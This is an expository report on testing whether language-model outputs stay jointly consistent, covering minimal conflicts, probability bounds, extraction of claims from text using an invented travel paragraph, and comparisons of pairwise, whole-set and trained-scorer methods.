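# Testing whether language models keep many individually plausible claims jointly consistent

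## What joint consistency means and why single checks miss its failures

Joint consistency is the property of a set of claims that all of them could be true at once. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write timelines, incident reports, directions and explanations of causes, and a text of that kind can be impossible as a whole although every sentence in it is plausible. Suppose a model's account of a warehouse fire contains these three claims:

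- The fire began before the alarm rang.
- The alarm rang before the guard came.
- The guard came before the fire began.

Any two of the three claims are consistent. The first and second give the order fire, alarm, guard; the second and third give alarm, guard, fire; and the third and first give guard, fire, alarm. But all three cannot be true, because together they imply that the fire began before itself.

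In this report, a claim is a single statement that can be true or false on its own. The three claims about the fire are pairwise consistent, because any two of them could be true together, but they are not jointly consistent, because all three cannot be true. They form a minimal conflict, which is a group of claims that cannot all be true but become compatible if any one is removed. Logicians call this a minimal unsatisfiable subset. A minimal conflict need not be the smallest one in a text, since the same text may contain one of two claims and another of seven.

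*Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) applies the idea to claims in ordinary language. It relies on the facts that adding claims to an inconsistent set never makes it consistent, and that every finite inconsistent set contains at least one minimal conflict. So three claims that cannot all be true make a report of three hundred inconsistent, and a tester can prove it by pointing to those three. A repair removes or revises claims until the rest are jointly consistent. It has to break every minimal conflict, but logic alone does not determine which of the three claims about the fire is false.

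Whether claims are consistent also depends on knowledge that the text leaves out. The circle is impossible only because no event precedes itself, and because if one event precedes a second and the second precedes a third, the first precedes the third. Each phrase must also refer to a single event. If the guard came, left and came back after the alarm, all three claims could be true. Claims are therefore consistent or inconsistent relative to a set of background assumptions, and two careful testers with different assumptions can reach different verdicts on the same text.

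The number of claims in a conflict depends on the background knowledge assumed. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes a case from Macaw, an older question-answering model, which answered yes to whether a sparrow is a bird, yes to whether a bird has feet, and no to whether a sparrow has feet. If we assume no background and read "a bird has feet" as "every bird has feet", these answers are a minimal conflict of three. If the background includes "sparrows are birds", the conflict shrinks to two claims. If it includes common knowledge about birds, "a sparrow has no feet" is false by itself, and checking that claim alone would catch the mistake.

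Checking claims one at a time can miss a contradiction when the evidence is incomplete, as it usually is. If nobody recorded when the guard came, for example, each of the three claims passes as plausible. With complete evidence, single checks would be enough, because an impossible set always contains at least one false claim. Sources can also disagree. He and colleagues point out that a set of facts drawn from several documents can contradict itself even when each fact has support in some document.

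Checking claims one at a time can also miss errors when all the evidence is available. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) presents MontageLie, a benchmark built from television transcripts and literary texts with their summaries. A language model alters the summaries so that each claim stays correct but the story they tell together changes. The altered summary may be a coherent account of something that did not happen. As in the fire report, the error lies in how the claims connect, which separate checks do not test.

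### Why checking every pair is not enough

The fire example shows that comparing claims two at a time can also miss an inconsistency, and He and colleagues prove that this can happen for sets built on any number of items from three up. In everyday terms, their construction is a staffing problem. Ana, Ben and Chloe each work exactly one shift, either day or night. The claims are that Ana and Ben work different shifts, that Ben and Chloe do, and that Ana and Chloe do.

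Any two of these claims have one worker in common, so both hold if that worker is on days and the other two are on nights. But the three claims cannot all hold, because with three workers and only two shifts, at least two must work the same shift (the pigeonhole principle).

The general version has *N* workers, *N* − 1 shifts and, for every pair of workers, a claim that the two work different shifts. That makes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 claims. Any two of them can be true together. If they share a worker, the assignment just described satisfies both. If they concern four different people, both are satisfied when one person from each pair works days and the other works nights. The remaining workers' shifts don't affect either claim. The whole set is inconsistent, again because there is one more worker than there are shifts.

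Checking larger groups of claims does not solve the problem. If we remove any one claim, such as the claim that Ana and Ben work different shifts, those two can share a shift, everyone else can have a shift of their own, and all the remaining claims hold. The full set is therefore a minimal conflict. With ten workers and nine shifts, it has 45 claims, and any 44 of them are compatible, so a tester who checked every group of up to 44 claims would find nothing wrong.

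This proof assumes the number of shifts, which is not one of the claims. A staffing report that omits the number of shifts is consistent, since a third shift would accommodate everyone. If the report includes the sentence "there are only two shifts", the three-worker conflict involves four claims, any three of which are consistent.

He and colleagues also write the three-worker case with Boolean variables, which take only the values 0 and 1. In this form a further difficulty comes into view, one of parity, that is, of odd and even. The claims are

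A ⊕ B = 1, B ⊕ C = 1, C ⊕ A = 1,

where ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same. Add up the three left-hand sides. Each variable occurs twice, so the total is even whatever the values are. The right-hand sides add up to three, which is odd, and no assignment can work.

If one claim is changed to its opposite, so that A and B are the same, the right-hand sides add up to two and the set becomes consistent, with A and B equal to 0 and C equal to 1. Changing a second claim as well makes the set inconsistent again. Each single change switches the set between consistent and inconsistent. The same argument applies to a ring of any length in which each claim states whether two neighbours are the same or different. The ring is consistent exactly when the number of "different" claims is even. Someone who has read 49 claims of a ring of 50 therefore knows nothing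 about whether all 50 are consistent, because the last claim determines whether that number is even or odd.

*Contextuality, Cohomology and Paradox* (2015) describes the ring with exactly one "different" claim. Its equations are x₁ = x₂, x₂ = x₃ and so on up to the last variable, which must have the opposite value to x₁. The equations are jointly inconsistent, but removing any one makes the rest consistent. In *Contextuality*, a paper on the foundations of quantum mechanics, Abramsky (2020) compares this kind of failure to the Penrose tribar, a drawing of a three-beam triangle that could not exist as a solid object, although each of its corners could.

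These constructions are worst cases. They show that a set of claims can be jointly impossible even when every small group of them passes, but they do not show that real texts contain conflicts of 45 claims. How large a group to examine then depends on how many checks are feasible, and the number of checks rises quickly with group size, since fifty claims make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples.

### Impossible and merely improbable

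A long text can have a high chance of containing an error even when none of its claims conflict. If a text makes fifty independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all fifty are true is 0.99^50, or about 60%. The text therefore has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error. Its claims are still jointly consistent, because all fifty could be true together.

Claims that cannot all be true may each be very likely. If *N* claims are jointly inconsistent, at least one is false in every possible situation, so their chances of being false add up to at least 1. Abramsky shows that their chances of being true therefore add up to at most *N* − 1. For the three claims about the fire, the limit is 2, an average of two thirds each. If a model reports 90% confidence in each of them, the total is 2.7, so its probabilities are incoherent. For fifty jointly inconsistent claims,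 the limit is 49, so each can still be 98% likely.

Knowing how probable each claim is therefore leaves a great deal open. For fifty claims of equal probability, the chance that all are true can lie anywhere between these limits:

| Probability of each claim | Lowest possible chance that all are true | Chance if the claims are independent | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 60% | 99% |
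| 98% | 0% | 36% | 98% |
| 90% | 0% | 0.5% | 90% |

When many claims each have a 98% probability of being true, it may still be impossible for all of them to be true, or they may be linked so that either all are true or all are false. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing how the claims are related, because the separate probabilities are the same in both.

The standard example is a lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner. The claim "Ticket 1 loses" is 99% likely to be true, and so is the same claim about every other ticket. But these 100 claims cannot all be true together with the claim that one of the tickets wins, which is certain. The probabilities of the 101 claims add up to exactly 100, the highest total possible for 101 claims that cannot all be true.

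*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes a case with the same structure, in which a writer believes every statement in their new book. Because readers have found mistakes in the writer's earlier books, the writer also believes, and admits in the preface, that at least one statement in this one is false. Each of these beliefs has good grounds, but they cannot all be true together. If a book makes 500 independent statements, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that it contains no errors is below 1%.

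One reply, from Henry Kyburg, who raised the lottery problem in 1961, is to give up the principle that anyone who rationally believes each of two claims may rationally believe the two combined as a single claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, reason on this view forbids believing a contradiction but allows many beliefs that cannot all be true. One objection is that paradoxes would lose their force if joint inconsistency were tolerable, since no one would need to resolve it. The encyclopedia suggests an answer on Kyburg's behalf, that inconsistency is tolerable in a large set of beliefs but becomes intolerable as the set shrinks. *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) likewise treats combining separately supported conclusions as unreliable under uncertainty.

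Kyburg's reply fits the testing of long texts fairly well. Expecting an error somewhere in five hundred claims is ordinary caution and gives no reason to reject any particular claim, whereas an inconsistent circle of three claims is a defect that someone can find and fix. The paradox also applies to disclaimers. "This summary may contain errors" doesn't conflict with any of the claims, because it states only a possibility. But if the tester counts "This summary contains errors" as one of the claims, every summary that includes it is jointly inconsistent.

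### Three meanings of "consistency"

Research on language models uses the word "consistency" for several different properties. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly agreed definition. Some studies gave none, and some definitions contradicted one another. Three of the properties this word covers are easy to confuse.

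Consistency sometimes means that a model gives the same answer when a tester rewords the question. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) measures this with 350 families of logic questions generated from templates. GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, was consistent on 86% of the families in propositional logic but only 50% of those with nested negation ("it is not the case that X is not Y"). The paper's main finding is that high accuracy does not guarantee stable answers, though template questions vary much less than ordinary language.

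In other work, consistency means that a model gives the same answer when asked the identical question again. Repeated answers can differ because a model normally picks its words with some randomness. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked each model 175 questions, twenty times each, and used another language model to sort the answers into incompatible positions. They chose short, clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers, because even a perfectly coherent model may vary its answer when a question is ambiguous or when it has no preference. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic held a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. The technique called "self-consistency" also uses this sense of the word. It samples several answers to one question and keeps the most common one.

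This report is about the third meaning, that different claims fit together. A model could place the fire before the alarm, the alarm before the guard, and the guard before the fire in every wording and on every sample. Its answers would be stable, but they could not all be true. Models also do the reverse, giving accounts that are each consistent but contradict each other. For example, one sample may give the order fire, alarm, guard, and the next may give guard, fire, alarm.

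Measurements on current models suggest that their answers can be individually plausible without being jointly consistent. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven models for related probabilities in separate conversations: how likely an event is, how likely each hidden explanation is (for example, that a news source is careful or careless), and how likely the event is under each explanation. The direct answer should equal the average of the conditional answers, weighted by the probabilities of the explanations, so any gap between them is an inconsistency. Asking some items in three wordings let Potash separate gaps that appear only in some wordings from gaps that persist across all three.

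GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 on a log-odds scale, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near even odds. Their answers also varied about equally with wording. The persistent part of the inconsistency was 0.11 for GLM, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.28 for Gemini, which is clearly above zero. Averaging several answers would remove much of GLM's inconsistency but not Gemini's. The uncertainty ranges for the two persistent parts overlap, so the ranking of these models is less certain than the finding that some inconsistency persists.

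None of these properties guarantees truth. Novikova and colleagues note that a model may be internally consistent and factually wrong. If the third claim about the fire is changed to "the guard came after the fire began", the account becomes consistent, even if in fact the guard came first and started the fire. A repair can even make a set of claims less accurate, by removing the one true claim that contradicted a false story. A consistent set may be anything from entirely true to entirely false, but an inconsistent set must contain at least one false claim, and a tester can establish that without knowing what happened in the warehouse.

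## Turning a text into claims that can be checked together

A test of joint consistency starts by turning the text into a list of claims. A badly made list can introduce conflicts that aren't in the text or miss ones that are. The practice of having a language model make the list comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which measured how much of a machine-written biography is true. A model broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and human annotators corrected the result. Other annotators checked every fact against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so judging whole sentences would have been too crude.

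Because FActScore checks each fact separately, it can afford to lose the connections between facts. A consistency test can't. This invented paragraph shows why:

> On Monday 2 March 2026 Maria Keller left Arden at 9:00 and drove 300 kilometres to Belmont, arriving at 11:00. Tom Reed, the surveyor she had come to see, met her there at noon. The next day she drove on to Corley because a flood had closed the road back to Arden, although a hotel clerk had told her that the road was open. Without the flood she would have been home that evening. The flood reached the road on Wednesday, and the police warned that it could stay closed until Friday. It reopened on Thursday, and Keller came home to find that her neighbour Tom Reed had spent all of Monday in Arden, mending her roof.

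The paragraph contains one clear conflict, because a flood that arrived on Wednesday cannot have closed the road by Tuesday. A second conflict depends on how fast people drive. Careless extraction would add several more that aren't in the text.

### How finely to split

The first sentence contains a departure, a distance and an arrival, which can be separated safely. *LLM-based Atomic Propositions help weak extractors* (2026) explains why in logical terms. A cut is safe if the extracted part carries less information than the whole, and bad if it carries more. Extracting "A" from "A and B" is therefore safe, but extracting it from "A or B" adds information, because "A or B" does not imply "A". The same is true of extracting "B" from "if A then B", which is equivalent to "not A, or B".

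Sentences with "because" are harder to split. "She drove to Corley" and "a flood had closed the road" both follow from the third sentence, so each cut is safe by this standard. But the two parts no longer show that the closure came first and caused the drive. A list could then read: Keller drove to Corley on Tuesday; a flood closed the road; the flood reached the road on Wednesday. Those three claims are compatible, so the list no longer contains the original conflict. The extraction rules of *MedSNIP* (2026), a benchmark for checking medical facts, avoid this in clinical cases by keeping a causal chain as one claim, but for consumer health texts they split a list of side effects into one claim per effect.

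Extractors lose such links in practice. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four annotators examine 451 facts that the extractor SAFE had taken from model answers. On average, SAFE extracted 24.5 facts per answer and lost 1.24 relations of time or cause. Of the facts, 12.68% were incomplete, and half of those lacked a condition. For example, one fact was that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more, but it omitted the condition that demand for gold jewellery disappears. When annotators completed the incomplete facts in a second sample, the fact-checking system's verdict changed for 24.9% of them.

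Splitting also has no natural end. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York could eventually yield the claim "California exists". Such claims lengthen the list but cannot create new conflicts, because they follow from claims already on it. A tester can stop well before that point, as long as each claim can still be true or false on its own.

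### Names and dates

Each claim has to make sense without the rest of the paragraph, so "she" becomes Maria Keller, "there" becomes Belmont and "the next day" becomes 3 March 2026. If "the next day" stays as it is, nobody can compare the date of the drive with the date of the flood. A wrong date can be just as harmful. If the extractor resolves "Wednesday" to 25 February, the Wednesday before the trip, the flood comes early enough to close the road before the drive, and the conflict no longer appears.

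*Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions* (2026) therefore divides the work. A neural model finds a phrase such as "within five weeks", and ordinary code calculates the date from the day of the patient's visit. The model's part is harder when it has more to do. In *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization* (2025), leading models at the time averaged 0.62 accuracy when they had to both find time expressions and write them in a formal notation. *Reproducing Omitted Temporal Expressions in Japanese News for Retrieval-Augmented Applications* (2026) gave its systems phrases that had already been located. A rule-based program resolved 97% and 94% of them correctly in two news collections, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did better. When the program had to find the phrases itself, it sometimes mistook durations such as "two days" for dates.

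The extractor has to distinguish the two Tom Reeds. If it writes only "Tom Reed" for both, the claims place one man in Belmont at noon on Monday and in Arden all that day, which is a false conflict. The claims therefore need to keep the descriptions "surveyor" and "neighbour". These don't strictly prove that there are two men, but most readers would take the paragraph that way. Treating "Maria Keller" and "Keller" as two women is the opposite mistake, and it hides conflicts because no claim about one can then contradict a claim about the other.

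Models also merge people while writing. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, describe a biography of "Dick Hanley" that combined a swimmer's birth in 1936 with an American football figure's death in 1970. Wikipedia supported each fact. They grouped facts that a reader would take to be about one person and checked each group against a single person's page. In a human evaluation of Llama-13b-chat, an older open model, this lowered the share of supported facts from 94.8% to 78.4%. The prompts used names that several people share, so the drop is weak evidence about ordinary texts. But the grouping rule suits consistency testing because it is based on how a reader would understand the paragraph.

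Software that matches names is fairly accurate, though less so when one thing has different names. In *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), a knowledge base built from a language model's answers, 98% of merges between entries with the same name were correct, compared with 91% of merges between entries with different names.

Sometimes a sentence is ambiguous even in context. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, discards such a sentence, and *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also instructs the model to stop. That is prudent for fact-checking, but in a consistency test it may remove one of the claims that conflict. It seems better to check the list of claims under each reading and call the text inconsistent only if every reading produces a contradiction.

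### Who asserts what

The hotel clerk told Keller that the road was open. If the extractor leaves out who said this, the list contains two contradictory claims, "the road was open" and "a flood had closed the road". Keeping the attribution removes the contradiction, because the author claims only that the clerk said the road was open, and the clerk could be wrong or lying. A tester can still check reported speech by keeping a separate set of claims for each speaker. For example, the clerk's statements would conflict if the clerk had also told Keller that nobody could use the road.

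Models have been poor at identifying who vouches for each claim in a text. *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) tested seven models on news sentences such as "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers". Here the author vouches that the company made the statement, and the company vouches for the phasing out. The models had to find each event, its source and that source's commitment to it. The best F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 78.9% for the author's own commitments but only 25.3% for those of people and companies quoted. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the low score partly reflects strict marking, which required exact matches. But the most common error was naming the wrong source, often the author instead of the person quoted.

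*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 895 short stories. The models had to list the narrated facts under an actor called "world" and each character's beliefs under that character's name. The best F1 for this extraction was 61.63%, and scores fell when models had to assign story facts to particular characters. Given a finished list, the best model labelled the beliefs with 85.95% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answer key after a trial on 21 stories annotated by people, so the scores partly measure agreement with that model.

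One cause may be a tendency to fact-check. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found that models asked about a user's stated belief tend to judge whether it is true instead of tracking that the user holds it. The same tendency would lead a model to record the clerk's remark as a claim about the road.

### Hedges and hypotheticals

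Dropping a condition or a hedge during extraction can create a contradiction that isn't in the text. If the extractor reduces "Without the flood she would have been home that evening" to a claim that Keller was home on Tuesday evening, that claim conflicts with her return on Thursday. Similarly, the police warning that "the road could stay closed until Friday" is consistent with the road reopening on Thursday, but "the road stayed closed until Friday" is not. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) instructs the extraction model to preserve negation, uncertainty, quantities, times and modality (words such as "may" and "must"), and not to infer anything unstated.

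Conflicts are rare when the extracted claims keep the text's hedges. "Keller may have gone by train" and "Keller may have gone by bus" are compatible, although she could not have made the whole journey both ways. A text that hedges every sentence will pass almost any consistency test, so a reader learns very little from that result.

### Which background facts to add

Keller covered 300 kilometres in two hours, an average of 150 kilometres an hour, which nothing in the paragraph rules out. If the tester adds the premise that nobody averages more than 120 on this road, the drive takes at least two and a half hours and Keller cannot arrive at 11:00. That conclusion also assumes that both towns keep the same time. If Belmont's clocks are an hour behind Arden's, the drive took three hours at an ordinary 100 kilometres an hour.

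*Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) uses the term "conditional contradiction" for a related case, in which a third document makes two others contradict each other. With the drive, the extra information comes from the tester. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark on outdated memories in AI agents, writes the role of background knowledge into its definition. A new observation *m* conflicts with an earlier belief *v* when

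*m* ⊨<sub>K</sub> ¬*v*,

which means that *m*, together with the world knowledge *K*, implies that *v* is false.

Language models can also supply the premises. In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, Feng and Hunter (2026) have a model write the unstated steps between two statements and then translate them into logic. The translation introduces errors of its own. They aim to show a relation that is already known, such as a contradiction. The risk is greater when the relations in a text have not been judged, because a model looking for a contradiction can create one by adding a false premise. Listing premises separately lets a reader reject them one by one.

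### The finished list

Square brackets mark a detail that the tester inferred, a notation Claimify also uses.

1. Maria Keller left Arden at 9:00 on 2 March 2026.
2. Keller drove 300 km from Arden to Belmont on 2 March 2026.
3. Keller arrived in Belmont at 11:00 on 2 March 2026.
4. Tom Reed, a surveyor, met Keller in Belmont at noon on 2 March 2026.
5. Keller drove from Belmont to Corley on 3 March 2026 because a flood had already closed the Belmont–Arden road.
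6. A hotel clerk told Keller that the Belmont–Arden road was open.
7. If there had been no flood, Keller would have been home on the evening of 3 March 2026.
8. The flood reached the Belmont–Arden road on 4 March 2026.
9. The police warned that the Belmont–Arden road could stay closed until 6 March 2026.
10. The Belmont–Arden road reopened on 5 March 2026.
11. Keller came home to Arden [on 5 March 2026].
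12. Tom Reed, Keller's neighbour, spent all of 2 March 2026 in Arden, mending her roof.

The premises are:

- **P1.** Arden and Belmont keep the same time.
- **P2.** Nobody averages more than 120 km/h by car between them.
- **P3.** A flood cannot close a road before reaching it.

Claims 5 and 8 conflict given P3, and claims 1, 2 and 3 conflict given P1 and P2. Anyone who doubts P2 can reject the second conflict and still accept the first.

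### Which claims to group

Twelve claims fit into a single check, but long documents may need to be divided. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) examines 405 rules for the behaviour of an AI model. These form over 80,000 pairs, and in almost all of them the two rules concern unrelated behaviour. The method assigns rules to topics and links those that share a topic, wherever they appear in the document. It adds links based on the document's structure, then checks clusters of related rules.

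A poor grouping hides conflicts. If a tester sorts the claims about Keller's trip by day, claim 5 falls under 3 March and claim 8 under 4 March, so nobody compares them. Sorting by road puts them in the same group. A safer procedure is to start with one claim, add every claim or premise that shares a person, place, event or quantity with it, and repeat with each addition until nothing new turns up. This misses no conflicts, because groups with nothing in common cannot conflict. But a biography ends up as a single large group, because every claim concerns the same person.

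Grouping can also bring together claims that only look incompatible, such as "Keller was in Belmont" and "Keller was in Arden" when they refer to different times. The conflict-detection prompt in *HVM-GraphRAG* (2026), a system for answering questions about complex documents, does not count such claims as conflicting if their periods do not overlap, but this works only if extraction kept the dates.

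### How accurate automatic extraction is

People who check extracted claims by hand find few errors. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors examined 410 claims extracted from 15 answers. They judged 99.8% faithful to the source and 96.8% understandable on their own, and found three claims missing from the extracted set. *VetScore* (2026), which covers veterinary answers, reports problems in 11 of 120 text segments, mostly small changes of meaning and incomplete splitting into claims.

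Larger comparisons show more variation. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extractors, all using GPT-4o, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot:

| Extractor | Claims that follow from the source | Checkable content captured |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

VeriScore was the most faithful but left out almost half of the content, along with any conflicts in it. In a newer comparison using the open model Qwen3.5, *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) found that between 91% and 99.6% of claims followed from the source, depending on the extractor, the texts and the judge. Results were weakest when an extractor that forces every claim into a subject, relation and object was applied to texts on abstract topics. The paper's own extractor, also called TriQua, adds times, places and causes to these three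 parts as separate qualifiers, and at least 98% of its claims followed from the source. Other language models did the grading, which adds uncertainty. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a model's grades for extracted claims correlated with human grades at only 0.6.

Even 99% faithfulness is less reassuring here than in fact-checking. One bad claim in fifty changes a fact-checking score by two points, but a single wrong date can make the whole list inconsistent. Faithfulness scores also don't detect lost connections between claims. The three claims that no longer showed the flood conflict would score 100%, since each follows from the paragraph.

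Splitting short texts into pieces may not be worthwhile. When the *TriQua* experiments tested short claims with the evidence supplied, giving the model the whole claim worked best. This scored an F1 of 86.2% against 85.9% for TriQua with the largest model, and 87.6% against 83.5% with a smaller one. Part of the gap arose because wrongly rejecting one piece causes the whole claim to be rejected, and a consistency test fails in the same way.

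Storing the original words beside each claim is an easy safeguard. In *Attributable by Construction* (2026), the model copies a supporting quotation for every claim, and a program searches the document for each quotation and drops any claim whose quotation it cannot find. If a check then finds that Tom Reed was in two towns at once, the tester can use the quoted words "her neighbour Tom Reed" to locate the relevant passage.

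## Using a language model to judge a set of claims and locate the conflict

A careful reader can find the two conflicts among the twelve claims about Keller's trip, but a tester with hundreds of longer lists needs a procedure. The tester can compare every pair of claims, show the whole list to a judge model (a language model that decides whether given claims fit together), or train a small model to score whole lists. The last option is to search the list by asking a judge model about one part at a time, using each answer to choose the next part.

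| Procedure | Calls for 30 claims | Can it detect a conflict among three or more claims? | Does it locate the conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing every pair | 435 | No | Yes, if two claims conflict directly |
| Judging the whole set at once | 1 | Yes | Only on request, and often imprecisely |
| Trained scorer | 1, after training on thousands of sets | Yes, on text like its training data | Only by scoring smaller sets as well |
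| Adaptive search | At most 25 for a conflict of three | Yes | Yes |

Checking every subset would find every conflict too, but 30 claims have 2^30 subsets, which is more than a billion.

### Comparing every pair

An entailment classifier takes two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The tester runs it on every pair and rejects the list if any pair is contradictory. For *N* claims this takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 4,950 for 100 claims. Comparing each claim only with the five most similar claims would cut the number of comparisons for 30 claims from 435 to about 150, but could miss a conflict between claims with very different wording.

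A pairwise check of the Keller list can detect the conflict between the flood closing the road on Tuesday and reaching it on Wednesday. It cannot detect that the drive is impossible, because the departure time, distance and arrival time conflict only when all three are considered together.

A less obvious weakness is that false alarms add up, because a list passes only if the classifier finds no conflict in any pair. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of compatible pairs, and its errors are independent, a consistent list of 30 claims has a 99% chance of failing. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance is still 35%.

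*Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (Song, Son and Lee, 2025) compared pairwise checks with judgments of whole sets. One of its two datasets, Set-LConVQA, consists of short sets of questions and answers, such as "what color is desk?" (brown) and "is desk pink?" (no). Changing one answer makes a set inconsistent. Every conflict in this dataset includes two answers that directly contradict each other, so a perfect pairwise check would find every conflict.

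GPT-4o did badly when it compared claims in pairs, scoring a macro-F1 of 0.566, against 0.926 when it saw each set whole. Macro-F1 here is the average of the F1 for consistent sets and the F1 for inconsistent ones, and labelling every set inconsistent would score 0.416. Missed three-way conflicts cannot explain the gap, because the dataset has no three-way conflicts without a contradictory pair. Song and colleagues report that the pairwise method tends to call sets inconsistent, as one would expect if false alarms on individual pairs add up.

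They also tried letting a set pass with some of its pairs flagged as contradictory. The pairwise models they had trained performed best when the limit was roughly 20% to 40% of pairs. Even at 20%, a list of 30 claims could pass with 87 of its 435 pairs flagged, which defeats the purpose of the check.

In *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024) had ChatGPT rate pairs of claims from 0 (inconsistent) to 10 (consistent). They suggest combining the ratings with sheaf theory, which studies when overlapping pieces of local information fit together into one whole. Their example has three claims: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. Any two of these are compatible, but all three together would make the same sky blue and red. ChatGPT sometimes gave a lower rating to the pair "flat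 planets have red skies" and "the earth is flat", and Huntsman and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is detectable. But those two claims are compatible, so the lower rating was a mistake. A judge that didn't make this mistake would give all three pairs a 10, the same ratings a consistent set would get. The paper only sketches the sheaf step and does not test it on text.

### Judging the whole set at once

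A judge model given all the claims at once can, in principle, detect a conflict of any size in a single call. Its task is to judge whether the claims could all be true together, which is easy to confuse with whether they are true. In the same experiment, ChatGPT 3.5 sometimes gave a rating of 0 to the pair "the theory of evolution has been conclusively demonstrated" and "the earth is flat". Its explanation was that science supports one claim and rejects the other. But the theory of evolution doesn't determine the shape of the earth, so this explanation checks the claims against the facts instead of against each other.

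Song and colleagues' second dataset, Set-SNLI, is a harder test for a judge. They took pairs of short sentences describing everyday scenes and combined them, using "not", "or" and "if", into sets of up to five sentences. Some conflicts appear only when at least three sentences are taken together. In the paper's example, one sentence gives two possible arrival times for a train, eight or nine in the morning, and two others each rule out one time.

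Longer tests merged up to four sets. GPT-4o wrongly rejected more consistent sets as they grew: 26% of single sets, 53.5% of those made by merging two, and 71% of those made by merging four, which contain about fourteen sentences. The newer o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, rejected only 1.5% of single consistent sets and 8% of those made by merging four. However, it missed the conflict in 18% of single inconsistent sets, and in about the same share when an inconsistent set was merged with three consistent ones.

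Some of these apparent false alarms may be real contradictions. Song and colleagues assume that merging consistent sets always gives a consistent set. But if one set includes "No couple is walking together" and another describes a couple on a walk, the merged set contains a contradiction unless each sentence refers only to its own scene. Since o3-mini accepted 92% of the largest merged sets, this problem probably explains only a small part of GPT-4o's errors.

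### Training a scorer on whole sets

Song and colleagues also trained a small language model to score whole sets. Their Set-Consistency Energy Network, or SC-Energy, reads all the claims in random order and returns one number, called the energy. Consistent sets should get low energy and inconsistent sets high energy. For a consistent set *S*<sub>C</sub> and an inconsistent set *S*<sub>I</sub>, the training loss is

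*L* = max(0, *E*(*S*<sub>C</sub>) − *E*(*S*<sub>I</sub>) + α),

where *E* is the energy and α is the gap that training aims for. Suppose α is 1, the consistent set has energy 0.2 and the inconsistent one 0.7. The loss is then 0.5, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. Once the inconsistent set scores at least 1 higher, the loss is zero and this pair of sets has no further effect.

Training uses eight such contrasts. Let C stand for a consistent set, I for an inconsistent one, and two letters for two sets merged. Six contrasts require C and CC each to have lower energy than I, CI and II. The other two require CI to have lower energy than I, and I lower than II, so that energy also reflects how much of a set is in conflict. After training, a set passes if its energy is below a threshold chosen on separate data.

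The rule that CI should score lower than I suits joint consistency poorly, because adding harmless claims does not reduce a conflict. Song and colleagues also expect larger consistent sets to score somewhat higher than small ones. As lists grow, the energies of consistent lists and lists with one conflict should therefore move closer together, and a single threshold should separate them less well. SC-Energy's results on Set-SNLI fit this, with the lowest accuracies being 95.7% on four merged consistent sets and 94.3% on three consistent sets merged with an inconsistent one. Both figures are high, but a real report may contain a single conflict among a hundred claims.

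These are the macro-F1 scores on both datasets, with the two OpenAI models reasoning step by step:

| Method | Set-LConVQA | Set-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, every pair | 0.566 | 0.493 |
| o3-mini, every pair | 0.908 | 0.655 |
| GPT-4o, whole set | 0.926 | 0.710 |
| o3-mini, whole set | 0.974 | 0.919 |
| Ordinary classifier, trained on the same dataset | 0.985 | 0.973 |
| SC-Energy, trained on the same dataset | 0.987 | 0.981 |
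| SC-Energy, trained only on the other dataset | 0.508 | 0.432 |

SC-Energy beat GPT-4o by a wide margin on Set-SNLI, but its lead depended on training with the same kind of data. When Song and colleagues trained it on only the other dataset, it did little better than labeling every set inconsistent. Adding 200 training examples from the dataset being tested raised the score to 0.727 on Set-SNLI and 0.914 on Set-LConVQA. The ordinary classifier, trained only to label sets, did almost as well as SC-Energy, so most of the gain in detection seems to come from training on whole sets and little from the energy method.

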